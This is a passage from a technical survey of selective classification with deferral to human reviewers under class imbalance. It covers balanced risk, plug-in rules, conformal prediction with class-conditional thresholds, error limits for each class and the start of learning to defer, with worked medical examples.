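*A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) gives one reason for weighting classes equally. Minimising balanced error amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common, so the best classifier does not change when class proportions do, provided the mix of cases within each class stays the same. This result applies to models that decide every case; with deferral, the number of cases sent to people still depends on class proportions.

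Changing the confidence score is a smaller step, but it does not reliably help. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. All 18 are designed to minimise selective error at a given acceptance rate. No method was best on every measure, and most differences between them were not statistically significant.

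### The balanced risk

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, worked out how a system should defer cases when balanced error is the goal. They divide the classes into K groups. A group can be a single class or a larger set, such as the head classes, which have many training examples, or the tail classes, which have few. The system should minimise this quantity:

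balanced risk = (1/K) × Σₖ P(model is wrong | model decides, case is in group k) + c × P(system defers)

The first term is the average of the groups' selective errors, and c is the penalty for each deferral. Group k's selective error has the denominator Aₖ, the share of all cases that are in group k and that the model decides. Each accepted error in group k therefore has weight 1/(K × Aₖ).

In the running example, the model decides 40 rare cases and 8,960 common ones. Correcting one missed rare case lowers the rare class's selective error by 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points, while correcting one false alarm lowers the common class's by 1/8,960, or about 0.01 points. One rare error therefore counts as much as 224 common ones, compared with 99 without deferral.

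When the model decides every case, an engineer can minimise balanced error by weighting each error by the inverse of its group's prevalence. With deferral, the weights and the choice of which cases the model should accept depend on each other. If a new threshold raised the number of accepted rare cases from 40 to 80, the weight of each error on a rare case would halve. Class weights fixed in advance will therefore generally be wrong.

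### The optimal rule

Let p_y be the probability of class y, and let w_y be the weight of its group, 1/(K × Aₖ). Narasimhan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best system follows two rules:

- It chooses the label with the highest w_y × p_y.
- It defers the case if that highest value is below Σ_y (w_y − m_y) × p_y − c.

The term m_y is an adjustment for each group, included because accepting a case enlarges its group's denominator. If the model in the example accepted one more rare case and labelled it correctly, the rare class's selective error would fall from 20/40 to 20/41. Differentiating the balanced risk shows that, at the best solution, m_y is the group's weight multiplied by its selective error.

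If every weight is 1 and every adjustment is 0, the second rule becomes Chow's rule, since the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike Chow's rule, the balanced rule uses all the probabilities, and its threshold varies from case to case. Suppose a model gives two images the same top label with a probability of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 falls on head classes for the first image and on tail classes for the second. Chow's rule treats the images alike, but the balanced rule will usually defer the second image before the first, because a mistake on a tail class counts more.

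Narasimhan and colleagues proved that retraining the model with a loss that weights each group by its inverse prevalence, then applying Chow's rule to the new probabilities, does not give the optimal rule. Suppose the rare class has a prevalence of 1%, so a rare error has a weight of 100 and a common one about 1. If a case has a true probability of 0.5 of being rare, the retrained model labels it rare with 99% confidence. If the true probability is 0.003, the model labels the case common with 77% confidence. Chow's rule would defer the second case first. But the expected weighted loss is about 0.5 for accepting the first label and 0.3 for accepting the second, so deferring the first case would reduce this loss more.

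### The plug-in algorithm

Narasimhan and colleagues' algorithm leaves the trained model alone and plugs its probabilities into the optimal rule. With two groups, only the difference between the two adjustments matters, because the rest can be absorbed into the threshold. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose the share of cases to defer and a value for the difference between the adjustments.
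2. Guess what share of cases the model will accept from each group, and calculate the weights.
3. Apply the rule to held-out cases with known labels, setting the threshold so that the system defers the chosen share.
4. Count the accepted cases in each group, recalculate the weights and go back to step 3.
5. After ten rounds, measure the balanced error. Try other values for the difference and keep the rule with the lowest error.

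The average error can be low even when one group's error is high, since error rates of 1% and 19% average 10%. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore also studied the worst-group risk, which replaces the average in the balanced risk with the highest selective error of any group. Their algorithm for it gives each group an importance and splits the held-out cases into two parts. It runs the plug-in algorithm on the first part with the current importances and measures each group's error on the second. It then multiplies each group's importance by the exponential of its error, rescales the importances to add up to 1, and repeats the process 25 times. If two groups start with equal importance and have errors of 50% and 10%, their importances become 0.60 and 0.40 after one round.

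The theoretical guarantee for this method applies to a system that makes each decision with a rule picked at random from the different rounds, so two identical patients could get different treatment. In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues used only the last rule, which avoids this problem but isn't covered by the guarantee.

### Results on long-tailed images

They tested both algorithms on long-tailed versions of the image collections CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object and animal), ImageNet (1,000 categories) and iNaturalist (more than 8,000 species). Classes with 20 or fewer training images formed the tail, and all others formed the head. Tail classes made up 3% of the images in CIFAR-100, 2% in ImageNet and 12% in iNaturalist. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for both kinds of error, averaged over five trials.

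| Method | CIFAR-100, balanced | CIFAR-100, worst group | ImageNet, balanced | ImageNet, worst group | iNaturalist, balanced | iNaturalist, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 | 0.883 | 0.409 | 0.685 | 0.131 | 0.162 |
| Classifier and deferral rule trained together for ordinary error | 0.483 | 0.785 | 0.526 | 0.784 | 0.200 | 0.246 |
| Chow's rule, model retrained with balanced loss | 0.359 | 0.570 | 0.213 | 0.274 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
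| Chow's rule, model retrained for the worst group | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.197 | 0.211 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| Plug-in, balanced | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.108 | 0.118 |
| Plug-in, worst group | 0.287 | 0.321 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.108 | 0.113 |

Compared with Chow's rule applied to the same trained model, the balanced plug-in algorithm cut the balanced area by 43% on CIFAR-100 and by half on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the area for the worse-served group fell from 0.883 to 0.416, while the area for the better-served group rose only from 0.135 to 0.168. The better-served group's figures are twice the balanced area minus the worst-group area.

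Retraining did about as well as the plug-in methods on two of the three collections. The fourth row shows the distributionally robust training that Jones and colleagues had recommended, which concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. On ImageNet its balanced area was slightly lower than that of either plug-in method, and on iNaturalist the differences were within the margin of error. The theoretical flaw in retraining clearly hurt results only on CIFAR-100. Even so, the plug-in method is convenient for an operator who has bought a model and cannot retrain it. Chow's rule still had the lowest ordinary error, as the theory predicts.

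These tests were easier for the plug-in algorithm than a hospital's data would be, because they provided more examples of rare classes for tuning. The original test sets have equal numbers of images in every class. Narasimhan and colleagues weighted these images to imitate the long-tailed proportions and kept a fifth of them for tuning. For CIFAR-100 this meant 2,000 images, or about 20 per class, however rare the class was in training. If a hospital set aside 2,000 of its own cases and 3% came from tail classes, it would have about 60 cases across all its tail classes.

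Tuning can overfit even with the larger supply of data. When Narasimhan and colleagues replaced their quick procedure with an exhaustive search on CIFAR-100, the balanced area fell by 0.018 on the tuning images but by only 0.007 on the test images.

The head and tail groups are also coarse. Each group's error is pooled across its species, so a species with 18 training images affects the tail's error more than one with five. The system could fail completely on the rarest species and still have a low tail error.

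### What happens when the system defers more

*Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate* (Castro, da Silva and Silva, 2025) proposes three faster methods, all of which drop the adjustment m and so avoid searching over its values. The static method bases its weights on prevalence and never updates them. The adaptive method recalculates the weights from the accepted cases, as the plug-in algorithm does. The filter-by-class method uses the static weights but sets a separate threshold for each predicted label, so that the system accepts the same share of cases under every label. In one set of simulations, tuning took 69 minutes for the plug-in algorithm, about three minutes for the adaptive method and almost no time for the other two.

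Castro and colleagues then tested the methods on images of lymph-node tissue, a tenth of which showed a tumour. They had 2,909 images for tuning, about 290 of them with tumours. All the balanced methods did well down to an acceptance rate of about 80%. Below that, the static, adaptive and plug-in methods got worse as the system deferred more images, and the plug-in algorithm failed completely at about 30%. Only the filter-by-class method kept improving, reaching a balanced error close to zero at an acceptance rate of 5%.

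One simulation by Castro and colleagues shows how misleading a low balanced error can be. Each test set had 50,000 cases, about 5,000 of them from the minority class. The adaptive method had the lowest balanced error at acceptance rates from about 70% down to 35%. Below 35%, it accepted fewer than 50 minority cases, and they stopped reporting its error. At that point it was deferring about 99% of the minority class.

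*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of imbalance, in which a router sends most cases to one expert regardless of class sizes.

### Deferring cases to improve a ranking

Judging the system by how well it ranks cases also stops the common class from dominating. The ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on how many cases each class has. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) looked for the deferral rule that gives the highest AUC among accepted cases.

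Positive cases with low scores and negative cases with high scores pull the AUC down. Pugnana and Ruggieri derived two score limits between which deferring a case raises the AUC, whichever class it belongs to. Their algorithm, AUCross, estimates the limits by dividing the training data into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. It then finds the midpoint between the limits and defers the required share of cases around it. When positives are rare, the deferred cases usually have scores well below 0.5, the score at which a confidence rule starts deferring.

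The difference is large in a dataset of borrowers, 6.7% of whom later got into financial distress. The table compares the two rules on 37,500 test cases at a target acceptance rate of 75%. The last row follows from the others.

| | Deferral by confidence | AUCross |
|---|---|---|
| AUC among accepted cases | 0.738 | 0.904 |
| Accuracy among accepted cases | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Positive share of accepted cases | 2.1% | 6.7% |
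| Share of all positives that the model decides | about 24% | about 75% |

With almost no deferral, both rules had an AUC of about 0.86. As more cases were deferred, deferral by confidence made the ranking worse, because it removed the borrowers with the highest scores and left mainly the positives that the model scored much like negatives. The confidence rule's accuracy of 98.0% is hardly better than the 97.9% from labelling every accepted borrower negative.

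Pugnana and Ruggieri consider AUCross fairer because it keeps the positive share stable. But a stable share means the model decides three-quarters of the positives itself. The accuracy figures imply about 1,700 wrong labels among the borrowers accepted by AUCross, against about 570 with the confidence rule. AUCross suits a bank that will then rank the accepted applicants and choose its own cut-off. On these figures, a clinic that closes the file on every accepted negative would probably prefer the confidence rule, if its reviewers could handle the positives that the rule defers to them.

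### Many overlapping groups

Fairness research usually compares groups of people, such as women, patients over 70 or patients at one hospital. One person can belong to several groups, so a separate threshold for each group doesn't work well. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) instead starts with a model whose probabilities are accurate in many overlapping groups. The system then applies a cost-based rule to each case, so one model can serve operators with different costs without retraining.

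In the version for groups, the system's accepted predictions must be accurate, and within each group it should abstain no more often than the best abstaining classifier for that group from a chosen family. Casacuberta and Kanade show that this is possible when the model is calibrated overall and multiaccurate, meaning that its average prediction is about right in every group. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group, is a stronger condition and takes much more computation. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of learning steps by four for the weaker condition and by 64 for the stronger one. The paper's experiments used synthetic data.

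Small groups need a very strict tolerance. Multiaccuracy averages a group's error over the whole population, so a tolerance of 0.001 allows the average predicted risk to be 10 percentage points off in a group that makes up 1% of patients.

These methods also don't directly protect a rare class. When the system decides whether to defer, its input includes the patient's age but not whether she has cancer. Accurate risk estimates for every age group and hospital would help to find rare cases, but a system could still miss most of the cancers within each group.

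Abstention can itself disadvantage the people whose cases are deferred. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that an institution could deliberately defer people it would rather not serve and cite uncertainty as the reason. Equal error rates among accepted cases would not reveal this, so an auditor would also need the acceptance rate for each group.

### How the rule compares with explicit costs

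With two classes, such as cancer and no cancer, the balanced rule becomes much simpler. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the system needs one probability cut-off for choosing the label and one deferral threshold for each label. The cost-based rule has the same form, since it defers every case between a lower and an upper probability. The two rules therefore differ only in where they put the thresholds.

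The balanced rule is a cost-based rule that assumes reviewers make mistakes on each class at the same rate as the model does on the cases it accepts. Moving the adjustment m to the other side of the inequality makes the cost of deferring a case c + Σ_y m_y × p_y. Because m is the group's weight multiplied by its selective error, this is exactly what a deferral would cost if reviewers had those error rates.

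When the guess is wrong, the rule can favour the worse system. Suppose system A decides 90 of 100 rare cases and gets 18 wrong, while system B decides 40 and gets 10 wrong, and they do equally well on the common class. The selective error on the rare class is 20% for A and 25% for B, so A has the lower balanced error. But if reviewers are perfect, A misses 18 rare cases in total and B misses 10. If reviewers miss 30% of the rare cases they see, A misses 21 and B misses 28.

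A system can also get a low balanced error by deferring nearly all the difficult rare cases. If it decides only the five easiest of 100 rare cases and gets them right, its selective error on the class is zero, but the other 95 depend entirely on reviewers. One remedy is the two-class method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, which separately limits the share of each class that the system may defer. The filter-by-class method doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it equalises acceptance across predicted labels, and the predicted label of a missed rare case is the common class.

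Another remedy is to average, across classes, the share of all cases in each class that the model decides and gets wrong. The denominators would then no longer depend on deferral, so each class's weight would be fixed at the inverse of its prevalence, and the ordinary cost-based rule would be optimal. The balanced risk has circular weights, which make it hard to minimise, only because it is calculated from just the cases the model accepts.

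### Whether classes deserve equal weight

Balanced error gives each class equal weight, so an individual case counts for more if its class is rare. Before any deferral, a missed rare case counts the same as 99 false alarms when the prevalence is 1%, and the same as 999 when it is 0.1%. If a vaccine made a disease ten times rarer, balanced error would give each missed patient about ten times as much weight relative to a false alarm, although the harm to that patient would be the same. An operator who uses balanced error is therefore still weighting misses against false alarms, but with a weight that depends on prevalence.

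The weight of an error also depends on how the classes are grouped. With one common class and three rare cancers, the common class has a quarter of the total weight if each cancer is its own group, and half if the cancers are pooled. Severity has no effect, so within a group, mistaking a melanoma for a mole counts the same as mistaking a wart for a mole.

One defence of equal weights is that nobody can set sensible costs for every possible confusion among 8,000 species, and equal weights at least prevent the model from ignoring most of them. In some collections, class sizes reflect how people gathered the data more than how common the classes are, so there is little reason for errors on larger classes to count for more. In medicine, one could argue that people with a rare disease have as strong a claim to a reliable diagnosis as people with a common one. That argument doesn't apply to fraudulent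 payments or cracked turbine blades, where the loss from a miss is easier to estimate and the class itself has no claim to fair treatment.

Even where the case for equal weights is strong, balanced error only ranks systems. A balanced error of 10% may be excellent for identifying beetles and unacceptable for detecting tumours. An operator who knows the tolerable error rate for each class can set those rates as limits, as *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) does, and then defer as few cases as the limits allow.

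## The case for a separate error limit on each class

A cancer clinic might promise that its software will wrongly clear at most 5% of cancers and wrongly flag at most 5% of healthy patients. A model that has to decide every case usually can't meet both limits, because changing the threshold to catch more cancers also flags more healthy patients. Deferral makes it possible to meet both, because the software can leave the cases that would break a limit to human reviewers. On this view, the institution sets the limits first, and the reviewers' workload depends on how many cases must be deferred to meet them.

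Supporters also think error limits are easier to choose than loss values. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, argue that the loss assigned to a deferral often has no direct practical meaning and is hard for practitioners to set. By contrast, a hospital board can discuss a maximum miss rate, and an auditor can check it.

### Two regions that may overlap

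*Classification with confidence* (Lei, 2014) sets separate error limits for two classes, α₁ for the rare class and α₀ for the common one. Each class has its own region in the space of possible cases. The rare region must contain at least 1 − α₁ of all rare cases, and the common region at least 1 − α₀ of all common ones. A case that lies in only one region gets that region's label, and a case in both goes to a person. Lei looked for the pair of regions that meets both limits with the smallest overlap.

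The best region for each class contains every case whose probability of belonging to that class is above a threshold, which is set to leave out exactly the permitted share of the class. Lei proves this by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given false-alarm rate. With these regions, the system defers cases whose probabilities fall within a band, as a cost-based rule does, but the error limits set the band's edges.

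An example from Sadinle and colleagues shows why each class needs its own limit. There are two classes, and the rare one makes up 5% of cases. Each case has one measurement, which averages −1 in the common class and +1 in the rare class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Suppose the operator requires only that 95% of all cases fall in the region where their own class's label is assigned. The regions that meet this requirement with the fewest labels per case on average contain about 98.7% of the common cases but only about 24% of the rare ones.

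With a separate limit of 5% for each class, 10,000 cases would divide as follows:

| | Common class | Rare class | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Model labels "common" | 6,068 | 25 | 6,093 |
| Deferred | 2,957 | 156 | 3,113 |
| Model labels "rare" | 475 | 319 | 794 |

The model now misses only 25 rare cases, but reviewers have to look at 31% of all cases.

Lei also required the two regions together to include every possible case. Sadinle and colleagues object that when the classes are easy to separate and the limits are loose, the smallest regions leave a gap, which Lei's solution fills with an arbitrary class. With two classes, a gap and an overlap can't both occur. For a case in the overlap, each class's probability reaches that class's threshold, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the thresholds add up to 1 or less. For a case in the gap, both probabilities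 fall short, so the thresholds add up to more than 1. If there is a gap, the operator could therefore tighten the limits without deferring any cases.

### Learning the regions from data

Lei's method estimates class probabilities and then applies thresholds to them. *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) avoids the estimates by fitting the two boundaries directly. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi asked how well any such method can do with limited data.

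They choose two rules, h₀ and h₁, from a fixed family, such as all linear rules. The rule h₀ returns 1 for cases in the common region, and h₁ returns 1 for cases in the rare region. The problem is then to

minimise P(h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 1)

subject to P(h₀ = 0 | common) ≤ α₀ and P(h₁ = 0 | rare) ≤ α₁.

Cases in neither region get the common label by convention. This can't break the error limit on the rare class, because a rare case outside the rare region already counts as an error.

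With n training cases, the deferral rate of their learner exceeds the lowest rate possible within the family by at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. They also proved that no learner can beat this bound on every problem, so halving the excess takes about four times as much data. The proof uses pairs of points in which one point is slightly more typical of the rare class and the other of the common class. Someone who knew which point was which could draw regions that don't overlap. A learner with too few cases guesses wrong in some pairs, and must then let the regions overlap to stay within the error limits.

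The n in this rate counts cases of both classes, but how closely the learner meets the limit on a class depends only on m, the number of training cases from that class. The learner may exceed the limit by about √(d/m). Adding common cases doesn't help with the rare class, because only rare cases can be used to measure how often a rule misses rare cases. With 10,000 training cases and a prevalence of 1%, the possible overshoot is about ten times as large for the rare class as for the common one. Even for a fixed rule that misses 5% of each class, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points on 100 rare cases and 0.2 points on 9,900 common ones.

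A learner that always makes the same decision on the same data cannot avoid some overshoot of the limits. Kalan and colleagues constructed a problem in which every pair of rules strictly below the limits defers every case, although a pair exactly at the limits defers none. They use randomisation to meet the limits on average. Suppose the limit is 5% and the rule might miss up to 7% of rare cases. The system replaces the rule, with probability 2/7, by one that puts every case in the rare region, which lowers the average miss rate to 5% or less. But a hospital that makes this draw once gets either software that may miss 7% of cancers or software that never clears a patient.

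To train neural networks, the paper replaces the error counts, which change in jumps, with smoother penalties. One version multiplies the penalties from the two rules, so the product is large mainly when both rules accept the same case. The table compares this version with Lei's method, using a 5% error limit on each class and averaging the results over ten runs.

| Dataset | Deferred, Lei's method | Deferred, product version | Errors on the two classes, Lei's method | Errors on the two classes, product version |
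|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal disorders, 310 patients | 35.1% | 25.9% | 3.3%, 5.2% | 4.7%, 5.4% |
| Telescope events, 19,020 | 59.7% | 43.3% | 5.0%, 4.9% | 4.2%, 4.9% |
| Vowel sounds, 5,404 | 56.1% | 44.8% | 5.3%, 5.4% | 5.5%, 4.8% |
| Motor currents, 10,638 | 28.3% | 1.7% | 5.4%, 5.1% | 4.4%, 5.4% |

On the spinal data, part of the improvement came from using more of the permitted error. The telescope result is more convincing, since deferrals fell by 16 points while errors fell by 0.8 points on one class and rose by less than 0.1 points on the other. However, neither dataset tests the method on a rare class, because the smaller class makes up 32% of the spinal data and 35% of the telescope data. There were therefore plenty of cases for measuring both error rates.

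### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a promise about errors that holds for any trained model and any sample size. In the split version, the engineer follows four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the labelled data and hold back the rest as a calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case a score, usually 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to its true label. A high score means the model gave the true label a low probability.
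3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible label would have. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The method assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any position among the N + 1 scores. Its chance of being among the lowest k is k/(N + 1), and the third step chooses k so that this chance is at least 1 − α. This guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities, so even a poor model produces valid sets, although they contain more labels.

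A single threshold guarantees coverage only on average over all cases, which is called marginal coverage. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) aimed for 90% coverage on the image collection ImageNet and achieved 89.8% overall. The predicted label sets contained the right label for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs.

### A threshold for each class

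The class-conditional version, a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates a separate threshold from the calibration cases of each class. Suppose a hospital has 1,900 calibration cases, 19 of them rare, and wants the prediction set to omit the rare label for at most 10% of rare cases. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 rare scores. The set omits the rare label for a new rare case only if that case's score is one of the two highest when ranked with the 19 calibration scores, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

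If the 18th smallest score is 0.97, the set includes the rare label whenever the model gives the rare class a probability of at least 3%. For the other 1,881 cases, a 5% limit puts the threshold at the 1,788th smallest score. If that score is 0.12, the set includes the common label whenever the probability of the rare class is at most 12%.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn such sets into a routing rule. The model decides a case when the set contains exactly one label, and a person decides when it contains two labels or none:

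| Model's probability of the rare class | Prediction set | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Common | Model clears the case |
| 3% to 12% | Common and rare | Person decides |
| Above 12% | Rare | Model raises the alarm |

Empty sets appear if the limits are looser. With a common-class threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.12, a case with a 2.5% probability of being rare would get neither label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call this a novelty rejection, as opposed to an ambiguity rejection when both labels are in the set. The name can be misleading when the scores come from class probabilities, because the case may just lie in the gap that Sadinle and colleagues described. Sending the case to a person is safe, but tighter limits might make the review unnecessary.

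### What the limit covers

The class-conditional limit bounds the automated miss rate. The model misses a rare case on its own only when the set contains just the common label. In the hospital example, the set omits the rare label for at most 10% of rare cases. This 10% includes any rare cases with empty sets, which a reviewer sees, so the automated miss rate may be lower than the limit.

Selective error on the rare class can be much higher than the limit, because it is calculated only over the cases the model decides. In the table of 10,000 cases with 5% limits, the model decides 344 rare cases and gets 25 of them (7.3%) wrong. A system that decided only a fifth of its rare cases could meet a 10% limit while getting half of those decisions wrong.

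Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues analyse the error rate among single-label sets under a pooled threshold. With two classes, a set with both labels always contains the true one, and an empty set never does. If the sets miss the true label at exactly the rate α, the error rate among single-label sets is therefore (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets. With α at 10%, no empty sets and half the cases deferred, 20% of the model's decisions are wrong. They note that earlier papers used inconsistent formulas for this rate and didn't properly adjust it for the size of the calibration set.

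The limit also doesn't bound the error among cases with a given predicted label. In the same table of 10,000 cases, 60% of the alarms are false, while only 0.4% of the cleared cases are rare. Both figures depend on prevalence. If prevalence doubled to 10%, the rare share of cleared cases would rise to about 0.9%, but the model would still miss 5% of rare cases. This constant miss rate is an advantage over rules that use calibrated probabilities, which need a correction when prevalence changes.

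However, the guarantee holds only if new rare cases resemble those in the calibration set. If fraudsters adopt a new method or a clinic buys a different scanner, the true miss rate can exceed the limit even if prevalence stays the same. The guarantee is also only an average over the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. With 19 rare cases and a 10% limit, there is about an 8% chance that the rare label will be missing for more than 20% of future rare cases.

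### Thousands of classes

Separate thresholds become impractical when there are thousands of classes and many have only a few calibration cases. With a 10% error limit, a class with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so every prediction set includes its label. If two classes are that small, every set has at least two labels and the system defers every case.

Clustered conformal prediction, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, pools classes with similar score distributions. It uses part of the calibration data to calculate several quantiles of each class's scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile. It then groups classes with similar quantiles using a standard clustering algorithm, and sets one threshold for each cluster from the rest of the calibration data. The prediction sets reach 1 − α coverage across each cluster. For a single class, coverage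 is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster.

One test compared clustering with separate thresholds and a single threshold on photographs of 663 families of plants and animals, with a coverage target of 90% and an average of 20 calibration images per family. Separate thresholds produced sets of 364 labels on average, compared with 3.4 for clustering and 3.1 for a single threshold. Clustering improved coverage only modestly over a single threshold: coverage for a typical family was 6.4 percentage points from the target, compared with 7.0. Classes with too few cases to place in a cluster get the pooled threshold and no coverage guarantee of their own, so clustering leaves out the classes that most need protection.

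Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, set a less demanding goal, high macro-coverage, which is the plain average of the coverage rates of all classes. Like balanced error, it gives every class equal weight. They proved that, for any average set size, macro-coverage is highest when the set contains every label for which

p(y|x) / p(y) ≥ t,

where p(y|x) is the probability of label y for the case, p(y) is the prevalence of the label, and t is a threshold. Suppose a plant has a 60% chance of belonging to a species that makes up 20% of all photographs, and a 5% chance of belonging to one that makes up 0.1%. The ratios are 3 and 50, so the rare species enters the set first. This makes sense because including a label adds to the coverage of its class in proportion to how typical the case is of that class, and the ratio measures exactly this,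 relative to how common such cases are overall.

The optimality result assumes that the true probabilities are known. In practice, the method computes the ratio from the model's estimates, which gives a score called prevalence-adjusted softmax, and finds t by ordinary split conformal prediction. This guarantees marginal coverage, but not macro-coverage or coverage for any one class. A botanist can also give endangered plants priority by multiplying the ratio by a weight for each species.

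Their other method takes a weighted average of the pooled threshold and the class's own threshold. If these are 0.80 and 0.98, equal weights give 0.89, so the class's label enters the set when its probability is at least 11%, instead of 20% with the pooled threshold or 2% with the class's own. An infinite threshold counts as 1, the highest possible score, so the labels of very small classes no longer enter every set automatically.

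Interpolated thresholds have a weaker guarantee, a marginal coverage of 1 − 2α. An average of two thresholds is never below the smaller one, so a true label that fails the averaged threshold must also fail the pooled threshold or the class's own. Each of these failures has a probability of at most α, so the probability of either is at most 2α. With α at 10%, the operator is therefore guaranteed only 80% coverage. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon constructed a case in which coverage falls to 81%, but on their plant and animal photographs it stayed close to 90%.

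*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) describes tail-aware conformal prediction, which adds a penalty to the score of any head-class label that the model ranks below a chosen position. The penalty grows with each rank below that position. Fewer head labels then enter the prediction sets, so the pooled threshold has to rise to keep marginal coverage at its target, and the higher threshold lets in more tail labels. A softer version penalises every label in proportion to its estimated prevalence.

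On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the method reduced the difference in coverage between head and tail classes from 2.2 to 1.1 percentage points, while the average set shrank from 36 labels to 34. The softer version cut the average coverage gap for individual classes from 19.0 to 15.9 points, which still leaves many classes far from the target. Liu and colleagues also proved that, for some setting of the penalty, the difference between head and tail is no larger than it would be without the penalty. This theorem proves little, because switching the penalty off would satisfy it.

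Smaller sets are useful to a reviewer who chooses from a shortlist, but they reduce the number of deferrals only if the sets shrink to one label. Cutting the average set from 36 labels to 34 probably saves few reviews. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that meet the coverage requirement and contain exactly one label as often as possible, while also keeping the average size small.

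### Limiting errors among accepted cases

An operator may prefer to limit selective error instead. In 2008, Hanczar and Dougherty proposed a separate limit on selective error for each class. Kalan and colleagues point out that the 2008 method adjusts only the two rejection thresholds on a fixed score, with no proof that the result approaches the best possible system.

Selective error is harder to control than the automated miss rate because it can rise when the system defers more, as it did on the rare class in the opening example. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, originally required a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) removed this requirement.

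For selective error, the method gives each calibration case a loss of α if the system defers it, 0 if it accepts the case with the right label, and 1 if it accepts the case with the wrong label. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted cases is at most α. If α is 10%, for example, 90 correct decisions and 10 wrong ones have an average loss of 0.1, and adding deferred cases doesn't change the average. The method chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the average loss is at most α.

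The selected threshold may fit the calibration cases by luck, so the guarantee allows a margin above the limit α. To calculate the margin, an engineer ranks the cases by confidence and finds how many places the threshold can move when one case is removed. The margin is proportional to the average of this count divided by the number of calibration cases. It is small when the model ranks cases well and the error rate clearly crosses the limit at one point, and larger when the error rate stays close to the limit.

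Angelopoulos applies the method to all cases together, so the selective error can be low even if the system often fails on a rare class. An engineer could run the method on the rare calibration cases alone, but the margin would then depend on how many there are. The resulting confidence threshold would also apply to common cases, because the system doesn't know the true class when it decides whether to defer. Calculating a threshold for each class and using the stricter one might not satisfy both limits, because a stricter threshold can raise the selective error.

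### The cost of a tighter limit

A limit fixes the error rate but not the number of reviews needed to meet it. In the two-class example, tightening the limit on the rare class from 5% to 1% would reduce the model's misses from 25 to 5 but raise the number of deferred cases from 3,113 to 5,665, or about 128 extra reviews for each miss avoided. A clinic without enough reviewers couldn't meet the tighter limit, and one with enough might save more lives by assigning them to other work.

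Someone who favours limits could reply that a hospital shouldn't be free to let software clear a third of its cancers because reviews are expensive. A 5% limit doesn't allow that outcome, which, as noted earlier, cost-based rules can accept. But the choice of 5% needs a justification too. With that limit, the system in the example starts deferring cases when the probability of the rare class reaches about 1.4%, which amounts to treating a miss as being as bad as 70 reviews. With a 1% limit, it starts at about 0.4%, which makes a miss as bad as 270 reviews.

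Reviewers' mistakes weaken the promise further. If reviewers miss 20% of the rare cases they see, the system with the 5% limit misses 56 of the 500 rare cases, or 11%. The 1% limit reduces the total only to 40, or 8%, because the model passes more rare cases to reviewers, who miss some of them. The 1% limit therefore understates these patients' chance of a missed diagnosis.

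## The case for routing by who is more likely to be right

A reviewer who misses a fifth of the rare cases may still be the better choice for a scan that the model would probably misclassify, but not for one that the model would almost certainly classify correctly. Confidence thresholds and class-specific error limits don't account for the reviewer's accuracy because they depend only on the model. Learning-to-defer methods estimate how likely the model and the reviewer are to be wrong on each case, and send the case to the reviewer only if the reviewer is less likely to be wrong. Papers on these methods call the reviewer an expert, although in many of their experiments the expert is another model.

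### Modelling the reviewer as well as the model

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018. Their training loss included both the classifier's mistakes on the cases it kept and the reviewer's mistakes on the cases it deferred. Earlier work on abstention had usually assigned a fixed penalty to each deferral.

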